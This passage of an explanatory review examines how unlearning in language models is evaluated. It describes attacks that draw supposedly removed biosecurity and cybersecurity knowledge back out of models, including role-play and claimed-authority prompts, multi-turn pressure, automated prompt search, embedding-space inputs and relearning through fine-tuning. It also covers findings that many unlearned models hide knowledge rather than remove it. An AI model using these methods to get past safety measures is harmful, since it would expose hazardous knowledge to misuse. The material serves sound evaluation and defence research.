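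The formula applies to each question separately, so using an average leak rate can give the wrong result. If the average is 2% because every question leaks 2% of the time, 100 samples per question expose about 87% of the facts. If it is 2% because two questions in a hundred always leak and the rest never do, the same sampling exposes only 2%. An evaluator needs the rate for each question to tell these cases apart.

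Repeated sampling is also the measurement most likely to make a model seem to know something it doesn't, because a model that guesses often enough will sometimes be right. If a never-trained model spreads its guesses evenly over 200 occupations, it has a 39% chance of naming the right one at least once in 100 samples. The judge's errors accumulate too. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of clean answers will flag at least one in a set of 100 clean answers for 95% of questions. A leak@100 score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also runs the same sampling procedure and judge on a never-trained baseline.

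Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, ask how much a limited number of samples can establish. Their measures put upper bounds on leakage that hold with a chosen confidence. If none of $n$ samples leaks, the highest rate still compatible with that result is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the confidence. For 100 clean samples and 95% confidence, this is about 3%. A model with that rate would leak at least once in the next 100 samples with a probability of 95%, so a clean run of 100 says very little about someone who will ask another 100 times. Bringing the bound down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean samples per question. Scholten and colleagues give further bounds for graded scores such as word overlap. In their experiments too, greedy decoding had wrongly suggested that unlearning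 worked.

As with output control, these bounds don't cover someone who searches for a prompt that raises $p$.

### Reading the activations

A probe is a small classifier that an evaluator trains on a model's activations. To test for Lorne's birthplace, the evaluator could run the model on true and false statements about many people, record the activation vector $h$ at one layer, and fit

$$\hat y = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

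where $\hat y$ is the estimated probability that the statement is true, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $w$ and $b$ are fitted numbers. The model doesn't have to answer, so refusals and gibberish don't get in the way. Lynch and colleagues used probes in this way to find the remaining Harry Potter knowledge.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* warns that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model. Training a probe doesn't change the model, but the probe's own weights can store the facts it trains on. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, and a linear probe on that many inputs can almost always fit any true-or-false labels for up to 4,097 statements, even random ones. Accuracy on the training statements is therefore not evidence that the model still holds the knowledge, so the evaluator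 has to test the probe on facts left out of its training.

A probe may still do well on new facts because the right answers are plausible, as when a person's name matches a country, rather than because the model remembers them. Training the same kind of probe on a model that never saw the facts gives a baseline accuracy. When no such model exists, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) offers a partial substitute, which is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. This corrects for what the probe can memorize, but not for plausible guesses.

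Probes also miss knowledge. A linear probe detects only information that a weighted sum of activations can extract, at the layer and token the evaluator chose. In the RMU model that Łucki and colleagues tested, reading the intermediate layers revealed almost none of the knowledge that another attack recovered.

A successful probe does not show that the model can use the information, since the information may have no effect on later layers. To test whether it can, a researcher has to change something inside the model and see whether its answers change.

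### Anthropic's study of 23 unlearned models

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, combined such changes with a different way of scoring multiple-choice questions. Working in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, they used publicly available models to which other researchers had applied unlearning methods targeting WMDP's cybersecurity material. They conclude that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

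The Argentine news site Infobae reports in *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) that the accuracy of the 23 models had dropped towards chance on the standard test of 1,987 questions. Shone and Dunlap then left out the answer letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers. For most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, 14 of the 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability.

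An earlier paper, *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), seemed to point the other way. It found that the accuracy of written answers correlates strongly with accuracy read from the model's probabilities, and inferred that unlearned models probably don't hide knowledge through the format of their answers. Both findings can hold, because a model that writes the wrong letter will usually also give that letter the highest probability. Reading the letter's probability therefore adds little, whereas ranking the answer texts doesn't use the letters at all.

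The count of 14 also needs to be compared with what a model without the knowledge would score. In biosecurity, the never-trained models of O'Brien and colleagues scored at chance when they rated each option separately. If cybersecurity is similar, a majority is well above that baseline. But the baseline could be somewhat higher here, because the count covers only questions that the original model got right, and those probably include the ones that are easier to guess.

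Shone and Dunlap also looked at individual neurons. A neuron in this sense is a unit inside a layer that adds one fixed vector to the activations, multiplied by how strongly it fires:

$$h \leftarrow h + \sum_j a_j\,w_j$$

where $w_j$ is neuron $j$'s vector and $a_j$ the strength of its firing. They found two patterns. In the models that did best on the standard test, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than before unlearning, and stayed weak on other text. Infobae compares this to a backdoor: the topic sets off noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer. With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a variant of RMU designed to resist further training), the middle layers appeared to compute the answer and later ones to suppress it. The damage in those models extended to text on other subjects.

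The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that, in several models, the researchers returned a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

The restored neurons were probably blocking knowledge stored elsewhere in the model, rather than holding the knowledge themselves. In the first part of the same research, deleting a single fact took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested, so the few dozen restored neurons could hardly have held the answers to a large set of questions.

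A second intervention avoids this objection because it restores nothing from the original model. Two methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions with the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%, according to 凤凰网. The direction is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answers to all of them.

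If the starting values refer to the same formerly known questions, these models ranked the right answer first less than half the time, so they were not among the 14 in the headline figure. But they still had the knowledge, though it was hidden, so the other nine models can't simply count as successes.

The study didn't test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack. Ranking the right answer first among four is much easier than planning an attack. The results also apply only to the methods used in those 23 models, and as Inc. Russia points out, they don't prove that complete removal is impossible.

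### Testing the metrics themselves

Researchers use so many measures that they also need a way to judge them. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built one in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared code library for unlearning methods and benchmarks. They score each measure on faithfulness and robustness.

To test faithfulness, they trained one group of models with the target knowledge and another without it. They then calculated how often the metric gives a randomly chosen model from the first group a higher knowledge score than one from the second. The result is 1 for a perfect metric and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance.

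A metric's robustness can be tested by changing the models after unlearning and measuring them again. One test takes an unlearned model and a model retrained without the forgotten material, and briefly trains both on some of that material. If the metric rises much more for the unlearned model, the metric probably missed knowledge in the first measurement. The other test stores the weights at lower precision. This can't teach a model anything, so a rise in the metric again suggests that it missed knowledge the first time.

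Extraction strength was the most reliable metric overall in OpenUnlearning's comparison. It measures how little of the true answer a model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. Its success may partly reflect the test material, TOFU, where a model learns each answer as a fixed sentence and exact completion is a natural sign of having learned it. The metric could miss much of what a model learned about a topic from thousands of differently worded documents.

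The faithfulness test is also limited because the models that learned the material show their knowledge openly. The harder cases are models like the 14, whose knowledge appears under one way of scoring but not another. A metric based on answer letters could separate the two training groups perfectly and still detect no knowledge in any of the 14. The robustness test is better suited to catching that mistake, but only if the brief training or the lower precision reveals the hidden knowledge.

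## Is knowledge forgotten if determined prompting can still draw it out?

Most evaluators choose their questions before the test, but a user who gets no answer can reword the question, switch languages, pose as the model's developer, or have a program try thousands of variants. These are all forms of elicitation, which means drawing out knowledge through the choice of inputs, without changing the weights.

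Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *REBEL*, argue that if a model has truly forgotten something, an attacker limited to prompts should not be able to recover it reliably. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, go further and say that no method should be able to. Taken literally, both standards would fail a model that had never learned the target knowledge. If a user asks such a model where the invented composer Edda Lorne was born, and adds that her birthplace is Estonia's oldest university city, the model will probably say "Tartu", because it can infer the answer from the hint.

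### The elicitation criterion

A workable criterion needs a comparison. Let $\mathcal{A}_B$ be a named class of attacks that stay within a fixed budget $B$, and let $s(a, M)$ be the share of the target knowledge that attack $a$ recovers from model $M$. The unlearned model $M_u$ passes if

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_B}\big[s(a, M_u) - s(a, M_0)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $M_0$ is the never-trained baseline and $\varepsilon$ is a small margin that the evaluator fixes in advance. In other words, even the best attack should recover no more than the same attack recovers from a model that never learned the target.

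The "best" attack here is the one with the largest excess over the baseline. Ranking attacks by raw score would put a prompt that states the answer, which scores 100% on both models, above a weaker prompt that works only on the unlearned one. An attack also includes any search for a good prompt, so the evaluator has to repeat the whole search on the baseline, because prompts found by searching against one model may not suit another.

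A claim that a model "resists prompting" should specify the class of prompts, because the phrase could refer to five paraphrases or to inputs that no person could type. The class should also include the plain question, which can draw out more than an attack does. In tests by Diamant and colleagues, a Zephyr model unlearned with SimNPO scored 45.6% on ordinary biosecurity questions but 41.4% under the attack they report as the strongest.

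Rybak and colleagues allow up to 4,220 prompts per question. Lucky guesses and judge errors accumulate as the number of prompts grows, as they do in repeated sampling. The baseline corrects for both if it is given the same number of attempts and scored by the same judge.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. Rybak and colleagues recovered only 1.75% of the forgotten TOFU answers from an RMU model with 1,000 random samples per question, but 16.5% with their prompt search. Results also differ between research teams. Łucki and colleagues used optimized text to raise an RMU version of Zephyr to 53.9% on biosecurity questions, while Diamant and colleagues reached only 36.4% with the best of several attacks, one of which was a version of the same technique. The two teams may have attacked different checkpoints, but a developer who had seen only the second result would have been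 too optimistic about how much the model had forgotten.

An attack can also fail because unlearning has damaged the model. RMU did best against the attacks on Llama 3 8B, where the strongest attack reached 28.1% in biosecurity. But the model's accuracy on 100 safe questions close to the forbidden topics had fallen from 100% to 26%, and its MMLU score from 60% to 40%.

### What an attacker can change

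| Class | What changes | Access needed | What can inflate the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The wording or format of the question | Chat | Hints or answer options in the new wording |
| Translation | The language | Chat | Names that look the same in both languages |
| Role or authority | Who seems to be asking, or whom the model should play | Chat | Pressure to answer, which turns "I don't know" into a guess |
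| Long conversation | The turns before the question | Chat | Feedback that rules out wrong answers |
| Automatic optimization | The whole prompt, which a program keeps revising | Chat with many attempts, or the weights | Lucky guesses, and hints from a program that knows the answer |
| Embedding space | The vectors that the model normally computes from input tokens | The weights | Vectors that carry the answer |

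The practice of attacking unlearned models in several of these ways goes back to Lynch and colleagues, who tested the Harry Potter model. To their knowledge, nobody had used jailbreaks to evaluate unlearning before. On ordinary prompts, the unlearned model's familiarity score was 77% lower than the original's. Two jailbreak prompts raised the score modestly, as did including the opening lines of the first book or a general summary. Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian did not close the gap between the two models, but the original also did much worse in those languages, so there was less knowledge to detect.

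All of these comparisons are with the original model. A model never trained on the books could also repeat names from the opening lines, which would raise its familiarity score. The increase is therefore weaker evidence of retained knowledge than it looks.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can recover knowledge that a model has supposedly unlearned. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the finding that unlearning draws a model's focus away from certain key words. Emphasizing those words in the prompt recovered about twice as much of this knowledge as random sampling did, even though the model always produced its most probable answer.

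#### Long conversations

Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested whether ordinary follow-up questions can draw out unlearned knowledge. They asked unlearned Llama 3 8B and Zephyr models multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, then asked for a second answer. In one version, they told the model when its first answer was wrong and removed that option. Accuracy rose from 25% to 76% for a Llama model unlearned with gradient ascent.

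The feedback also helps a model with no knowledge. A guesser gets 25% of questions right on the first try and a third of the remaining 75% on the second, for a total of 50%. On second tries alone, the gradient-ascent model was right 68% of the time, about twice the 33% expected from guessing. The RMU version of Llama was right 37% of the time.

The most convincing result comes from a version in which the researchers gave no feedback and only asked the model to reconsider. The accuracy of a Llama model unlearned with NPO and a retain term rose from 25.4% to 52.8%, although it changed its answer on only 32.6% of the questions. At least 84% of those changes must therefore have been from a wrong answer to the right one. Switching at random from a wrong answer to another option would give the right one a third of the time.

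This model had also dropped from 57% to 30% on MMLU, so unlearning had suppressed its answers on many subjects besides biosecurity. A simple follow-up question got past that suppression, at least for biosecurity. The effect was smaller in Zephyr, where the score rose from 25.5% to 36.6% with the same combination of methods.

Earlier turns about other questions had a smaller effect. The score of a Llama model unlearned with NPO rose from 25.8% to 33.0% after a conversation about the target topic, and to 33.4% after multiple-choice questions on sociology. Both scores are below the roughly 40% that O'Brien and colleagues measured in models pretrained without the topic, so the gains may reflect a repaired ability to answer rather than recovered knowledge. RMU models were more stable, but Pan and Wang suggest that rigidity may be the reason. The RMU version of Llama changed an answer only 18%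 of the time when they told it the answer was wrong.

#### Automatically optimized inputs

REBEL, the method that Rybak and colleagues propose, uses one language model to write prompts and another to score how much the replies reveal. The first model then revises the most promising prompts. The search needs only chat access to the unlearned model. This table gives the share of 400 TOFU questions for which each approach drew out the answer, with repeated sampling as defined in *Leak@k*:

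| Unlearning method | Plain question | 1,000 samples | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.0% | 45.3% | 60.0% |
| NPO | 4.8% | 18.8% | 36.3% |
| AltPO | 1.5% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| "I don't know", preference training | 0.0% | 4.8% | 22.0% |
| "I don't know", ordinary training | 0.5% | 3.3% | 22.0% |
| RMU | 0.3% | 1.8% | 16.5% |
| GradDiff | 0.0% | 1.8% | 8.3% |

Judge errors probably explain little of this, because 1,000 samples from the RMU model triggered the judge on so few questions. A more serious problem is that the model writing the prompts sees the true answer, which makes the search a harder test but can also let hints into the prompts. Diamant and colleagues dropped a similar method because they found that its prompts often leaked clues or partial answers. The main REBEL experiments don't attack a model that was never trained on the material to be forgotten, so they can't show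 how much hints and guesses contributed.

The search succeeded on 31% to 93% of 100 biosecurity questions from WMDP, depending on the unlearning method. The missing baseline matters even more here because the search is given the correct letter as its target, and a prompt might push a model towards that letter without drawing on any knowledge of biology.

*Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) also automates the search for prompts and counts a leak when a reply contains at least one correct reference to the books. It compares the unlearned model's forget quality with that of ICLM-7B, a model whose pretraining did not include the series. A search for prompts needs such a model as a baseline.

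#### Embedding space

A language model converts each input token into a vector, and someone with the weights can instead supply vectors that match no token. Rybak and colleagues cite 2024 research by Schwinn and colleagues in which such inputs undermined both safety training and unlearning in open models.

This class allows far more inputs than ordinary text does. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry about 340 bits, while twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can carry about 1.3 million. An optimizer that aims at a known answer could write that answer into the vectors, so a success is weak evidence that the model kept the knowledge unless the same optimization fails on a model never trained on it.

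### The University of Massachusetts and Microsoft study

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, compared several classes of attack on the same models. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on all the TOFU authors, then applied four fine-tuning methods to make it forget two of them (40 questions). They attacked each resulting model in eight ways, using a language model to revise unsuccessful prompts, as in REBEL. Another model, fine-tuned on TOFU, scored how much of the true answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

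| | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.919 | 0.765 |
| Role-play | 75.0% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Claimed authority | 82.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Text completion | 72.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Multiple choice | 47.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |

*Forgotten, or just hidden?*, a post by Gupta and colleagues on Microsoft's research blog (30 November 2026), describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. The unprotected model averaged 87.5%, so the attacks seemed to recover nearly everything. Plain translations into seven languages leaked information in only 2.95% of cases.

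#### How good is the judge?

To check the judge, one of the researchers labelled ten replies without seeing their scores and agreed with the judge on seven. The researchers chose the ten to cover all the methods and attacks, so the sample can't provide an error rate. In TOFU, the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti has a florist for a father and a game developer for a mother. The SimNPO model replied that they were an architect and a journalist. The judge scored this reply 0.739, higher than four of the five replies that the researcher labelled as clear disclosures, so no threshold could sort these replies correctly. One of those four disclosures scored just 0.190 and so counted as a failed attack.

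The false reply repeats 11 of the 14 words in the true answer, in the same order, which may explain its score. Gupta and colleagues report a correlation of 0.924 between the judge's scores and ROUGE-L, and take it as support for the judge. But ROUGE-L also gives high scores to false answers that reuse the true answer's wording, so the correlation could mean that both measures score such answers too highly.

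The low threshold may also have affected RMU's figure especially. In two of the audited replies, the RMU model wrongly described an invented novelist as an expert on computer programming. These replies scored 0.189 and 0.213, on either side of the threshold. RMU was the weakest method in this study but the second strongest on TOFU in REBEL, whose judge treated replies scoring around 0.8 as not leaked. The two studies also differ in model size and in the number of forgotten authors, so the threshold may explain only part of the difference in RMU's ranking.

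#### What would a never-trained model have scored?

The paper's showcase example is the SimNPO model's reply that Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. The surname means "the Kuwaiti", so a model never trained on information about this author could easily give the same answer. Another reply in the audit correctly identifies him as male, which his first name already suggests.

Gupta and colleagues do not attack a model that was never trained on the forgotten authors, either in their main results or in the appendix, which is mostly about the audit. They could have done so without training another model, because measuring forget quality already requires a reference model trained only on the retained authors.

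Without a floor, the recovery score could be almost anything. The floors below are invented, and the original model's score is 87.5% throughout:

| Score of a never-trained model | Recovery from NPO | Recovery from RMU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 96% |
| 50% | 61% | 91% |
| 70% | 16% | 82% |

It is also unclear which model produced the 87.5%, because the paper doesn't define the "unprotected base model". It is presumably the version that learned all the authors, but elsewhere the paper calls plain Llama its base language model. If the figure came from plain Llama, which never learned about these authors, it would be the level expected with no knowledge of them, and every unlearned model would be below it.

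Still, some of the knowledge clearly survived. The AltPO model named the prize that Al-Kuwaiti had won, the Prix Goncourt, and described it in the same words as the training answer. Two other replies reproduced sentences too long and specific to be guesses, and the prompts contained none of the information. The study shows that attacks can draw out retained knowledge from models with high forget quality, but not how often.

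#### Are translations really safer?

The two headline rates come from different tests. Each translated question was asked once, and a reply counted as a leak if its ROUGE-L exceeded 0.3. The English attacks used a program to revise the prompts and a judge with a different threshold. Gupta and colleagues warn against treating the two rates as equivalent.

Leakage was 10% in German under all four unlearning methods, 5% in Spanish, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The zeros could reflect the writing system if the scorer compared replies with English reference answers, because a correct reply in another script would share almost no words with the reference. The study also gives no score for the original model on the translated questions, so it is unclear how much knowledge there was to recover.

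### Knowledge that the prompt supplies

One audited question was how a fictional author's LGBTQ+ identity influenced his work. The model replied in general terms about inclusion and diverse characters, and the researcher labelled this a partial leak. Most of the reply follows from the question, so a model that had never been trained on information about the author could have written much the same.

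Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that in-context learning limits what unlearning can achieve. In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. It lets a user reintroduce removed knowledge, or introduce knowledge that the model never had.

In their example, a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model. The model still knows what cats and stripes are, because it needs those concepts to talk about other animals. If a user explains that a tiger is a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. Removing the concept of stripes as well would damage its knowledge of zebras.

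A model retrained without any mention of tigers would do the same, so the unlearned model passes the elicitation criterion. The developer has succeeded if the aim was to remove what training had taught about tigers, but not if it was to stop the model from helping anyone with tigers, and better unlearning wouldn't change that. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to prevent dangerous uses need content filters even after exact unlearning. They exclude privacy from the argument, which makes sense because someone who pastes an address into a chat already has it.

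The problem is more serious when the user has to supply less. A user who must paste in a complete procedure gains little when the model repeats it, but one who needs to add only a definition may gain a good deal, because the model provides the rest.

Giving the same prompts to a model never trained on the data to be forgotten separates retained knowledge from what the prompt supplies. Suppose an unlearned model answers 6% of questions correctly when asked plainly and 50% when the prompt includes background material, while the never-trained model goes from 5% to 35%. The background material then accounts for about 30 points of the unlearned model's 44-point gain. With the same material, the unlearned model scores 15 points higher than the never-trained model, which is evidence of retained knowledge. This gap may be an underestimate if unlearning has made the model worse at using background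 material.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by putting less information in their prompts. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in its summary of research on unlearning evaluations, recommends "minimal information injection". For elicitation, this favours prompts that ask a model to reconsider over prompts that contain related facts, and searches in which the program writing the prompts doesn't have the answer.

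### Can a finite test establish the criterion?

Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 can form about $10^{102}$ different inputs. However many an evaluator tries, one of the others might still draw out the knowledge. This objection is correct for a claim about all possible inputs, which testing can refute but can't confirm.

This objection has less force against a claim about a particular attack. A search with a fixed budget is repeatable, so an evaluator can estimate how much more it recovers from the unlearned model than from the baseline, given enough questions. When both recovery rates are near 20% and the results are independent, the difference has a standard error of about nine percentage points with 40 questions and about three with 400. Even 400 questions would be too few to confirm a margin of three points with much confidence.

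It is harder to judge whether a model would withstand attacks that nobody has tried. Testing it with attacks that require more access to the model, such as fine-tuning, can help. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* cites research by Che and colleagues suggesting that fine-tuning attacks tend to recover at least as much knowledge as prompting does. Withstanding fine-tuning is therefore indirect evidence that a model would also withstand untested prompts, though there may be exceptions.

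An evaluator can also increase the budget until further attempts add little. In REBEL's trials on SimNPO, most successes came in the early rounds, but the share of answers recovered ranged from 42% to 51% depending on how the search was divided up. A plateau therefore applies only to the search that produced it. When someone publishes a stronger attack, the developer has to run it on both models and report the results again.

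## Is knowledge forgotten if fine-tuning or a change to the weights brings it back?

Suppose an unlearned model can no longer name the birthplace of the invented composer Edda Lorne. Someone fine-tunes it on the sentence "Edda Lorne was born in Tartu", asks again and gets the right answer. The fine-tuning taught the model the answer, and would have done so just as well for a model that had never come across Lorne, so the result doesn't show that unlearning failed.

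Many relearning tests share this weakness. *BLADE* (2026), for example, introduces an unlearning method and then fine-tunes the unlearned models on the TOFU forget set itself. Both BLADE and a rival method do worse afterwards. Unless readers know how a model that never learned that set responds to the same training, they can't tell how much of the change is recovery rather than ordinary learning.

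An evaluator can avoid this problem by leaving some of the facts out of the fine-tuning and testing only those. Another way is to give the same fine-tuning to a model that had never been trained on any of the facts and compare the results.

### Deeb and Roger's split test

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger developed the first approach in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They start from a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights of the trained model and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

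$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. Had it been 1949, the weights after unlearning should look no different, apart from the random variation between training runs. The definition only suits facts that are practically impossible to guess.

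Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that don't help anyone work out the others.
2. Divide them at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$.
3. Apply the unlearning method to both groups.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on $T$.
5. Test it on $V$.

Training on $T$ should also bring back the answers to $V$ if unlearning only suppressed them, because the training should weaken that suppression. If unlearning removed the facts instead, the model could not recover the answers to $V$ from $T$.

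This reasoning fails if the groups share information. Suppose $T$ includes the fact that Lorne's first opera opened in 1931, on her 27th birthday, and $V$ asks for her year of birth. Any model that learns the first fact can work out 1904, even if it had never been trained on text about her before. A correct answer could then come from subtraction rather than from knowledge that survived unlearning. If $V$ instead asks for an unrelated composer's birth year, the model can't work it out from the fact about Lorne's opera.

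To avoid such overlaps, Deeb and Roger cut the 3,260 biosecurity and cybersecurity questions in WMDP to 785, because many covered the same information or relied on the same skill. For another dataset, they paired random names with random birth years. They then took a model that had never learned any of these birthdays and fine-tuned it on $T$. Its best score on $V$ was 31.2%, and chance is 25% with four options, so fine-tuning on $T$ taught the model very little about the answers in $V$.

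Even so, an early version of the birthday data listed a few names twice with different dates, and with that version the attack recovered the birthdays after every unlearning method. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to remove the duplicates, and the attack then failed to recover most of the birthdays after two of the three methods. They don't explain why a few repeated names made such a difference, but it shows that the test can be very sensitive to small changes in its data.

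#### What the test found

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts. Three tested knowledge from pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, the reduced WMDP set, and MMLU questions grouped into subjects with little overlap. The fourth was the set of invented birthdays, which the model first learned through fine-tuning. Each test used 628 facts for $T$ and 157 for $V$.

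Deeb and Roger tried gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on incorrect answers. They chose settings that cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on the material it was meant to keep. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the later fine-tuning and testing used multiple-choice questions, so that the result wouldn't depend on one wording. They report

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on } V \text{ after training on } T}{\text{accuracy of the original model on } V \text{ after training on } T}$$

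For facts from pretraining, the rate exceeded 88% with all three methods. Unlike the recovery score, this ratio doesn't subtract a floor, so it looks high even for a model that guesses. If the original model scored 60%, guessing would give a rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 53%, which is still 79% of the way from chance to the original model's accuracy.

For the birthdays, the conclusion depends on the choice of floor. After gradient ascent and after training on incorrect answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. The original model can't have scored more than 100%, so the unlearned models must have scored below 35%, close to the 31.2% scored by the model that never learned the birthdays. These two methods may therefore have removed nearly all knowledge of the birthdays. After RMU, the recovery rate was high even for the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning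 makes superficial changes, which are easier to reverse than those from pretraining.

Another possibility is that the attack can't find hidden birthdays. To test this, they built a model that was certain to contain some. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%, and then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on the others stayed at 82%. Training on $T$ raised accuracy on the forgotten ones to 83%. The attack can therefore recover birthdays that have been hidden person by person, at least in this artificial case.

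The need to protect other knowledge doesn't explain the high recovery rates for pretraining facts either. Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy on knowledge it should have kept fell to 25%, and they could still recover most of the dates of historical events.

A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on $T$ might leave $V$ hidden. The test also needs many independent facts, so it doesn't suit a skill such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next.

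### Does the model relearn faster than one that never knew?

When a never-trained model is available, the evaluator can fine-tune on the target facts themselves. Let $s_u(t)$ be the unlearned model's score after $t$ steps of training, and $s_0(t)$ the never-trained model's score after the same training. The unlearned model passes if

$$s_u(t) \le s_0(t) + \varepsilon$$

at every step up to a stated limit, where $\varepsilon$ is a small margin. Suppose the never-trained model takes 1,000 steps to reach 50% and the unlearned model takes 50. Whatever is left in the unlearned model's weights has saved its user 95% of the training.

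Both the unlearned model and the one retrained without the deleted facts need the same fine-tuning, because the retrained model can also recover some of those facts. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) reports this for knowledge-graph embeddings, which are models that store facts as links between people, places and other things. If only the unlearned model had been fine-tuned before the comparison, gains of this kind would have been counted as hidden knowledge.

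An unlearned model may relearn slowly because it has become hard to train on anything, even if it still holds the knowledge. The evaluator can check this by teaching an unrelated subject, new to both models, to the unlearned model and the one it is compared with. The evaluator should also train each model with the settings that work best for it, since an attacker would look for them.

#### Identical answers, different learning speeds

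Unlearning of outputs is closest to perfect when a model gives the same probabilities as one that never learned the topic. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) built such a model in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They pretrained a small language model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and another on the English text alone. The second model served as the "oracle", the example of a model that never learned Korean.

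They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost identical. As a control, they trained a model with random starting weights to do the same. Finally, they fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates.

The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the control learned it at nearly the oracle's speed. A second experiment, in which the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, showed the same pattern.

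Both students had learned to imitate the same teacher, so the difference probably comes from their starting weights. The bilingual model had learned to behave like an English-only model without losing what it had learned from the Korean text. Behaving almost exactly like a model that never learned something therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to relearning it. This model still wouldn't count as unlearned under the classical definition, which compares weights as well as outputs.

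#### Starting again from random weights

The control model suggests distillation as a remedy, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. The new model can learn only what the original's outputs reveal. Lee and colleagues first applied an ordinary unlearning method, then distilled the result into a model of the same size that started with random weights. For the distillation, they used pretraining text without labelling which parts were unwanted.

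The distilled models relearned much more slowly than the unlearned ones and, in some cases, about as slowly as a model retrained on filtered data. The result depends on how well the initial unlearning worked, because a teacher whose outputs still contain some of the target knowledge can pass it on. In arithmetic, accuracy after RMU was still 6.8% on the forgotten operations and only 62% on the others, and distillation helped less.

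Training a fresh copy is expensive. To lower the cost, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model's weights and repair them through distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard. A higher $\alpha$ increases resistance but makes the repair take longer. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

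Those figures come from the small models, which had to forget a whole language or a kind of arithmetic. On WMDP, with a 2-billion-weight model, the method also slowed relearning, but it lowered MMLU by about 4.9%, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues think they repaired this model too little. They distilled it on 0.015% as much text as was used in its original pretraining.

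### Relearning from text that leaves the answers out

An attacker may not need any of the target facts to bring the knowledge back. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, call their method "benign relearning" because it fine-tunes the model on harmless text related to the topic. For WMDP, they had GPT write general background paragraphs from public articles and checked that none directly answered a test question. For a Harry Potter novel, they had GPT write facts about the main characters, without any of the book's text.

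The table gives scores for Zephyr 7B on WMDP and Llama 2 7B on the novel. GPT-4 rated the WMDP answers from 1 to 10. For the novel, each model continued 15 passages, and the score is the word overlap with the real continuation, from 0 to 1. The original models scored 5.9 on WMDP and 0.84 on the novel.

| Unlearning method | WMDP, unlearned | WMDP, relearned | Novel, unlearned | Novel, relearned |
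|---|---|---|---|---|
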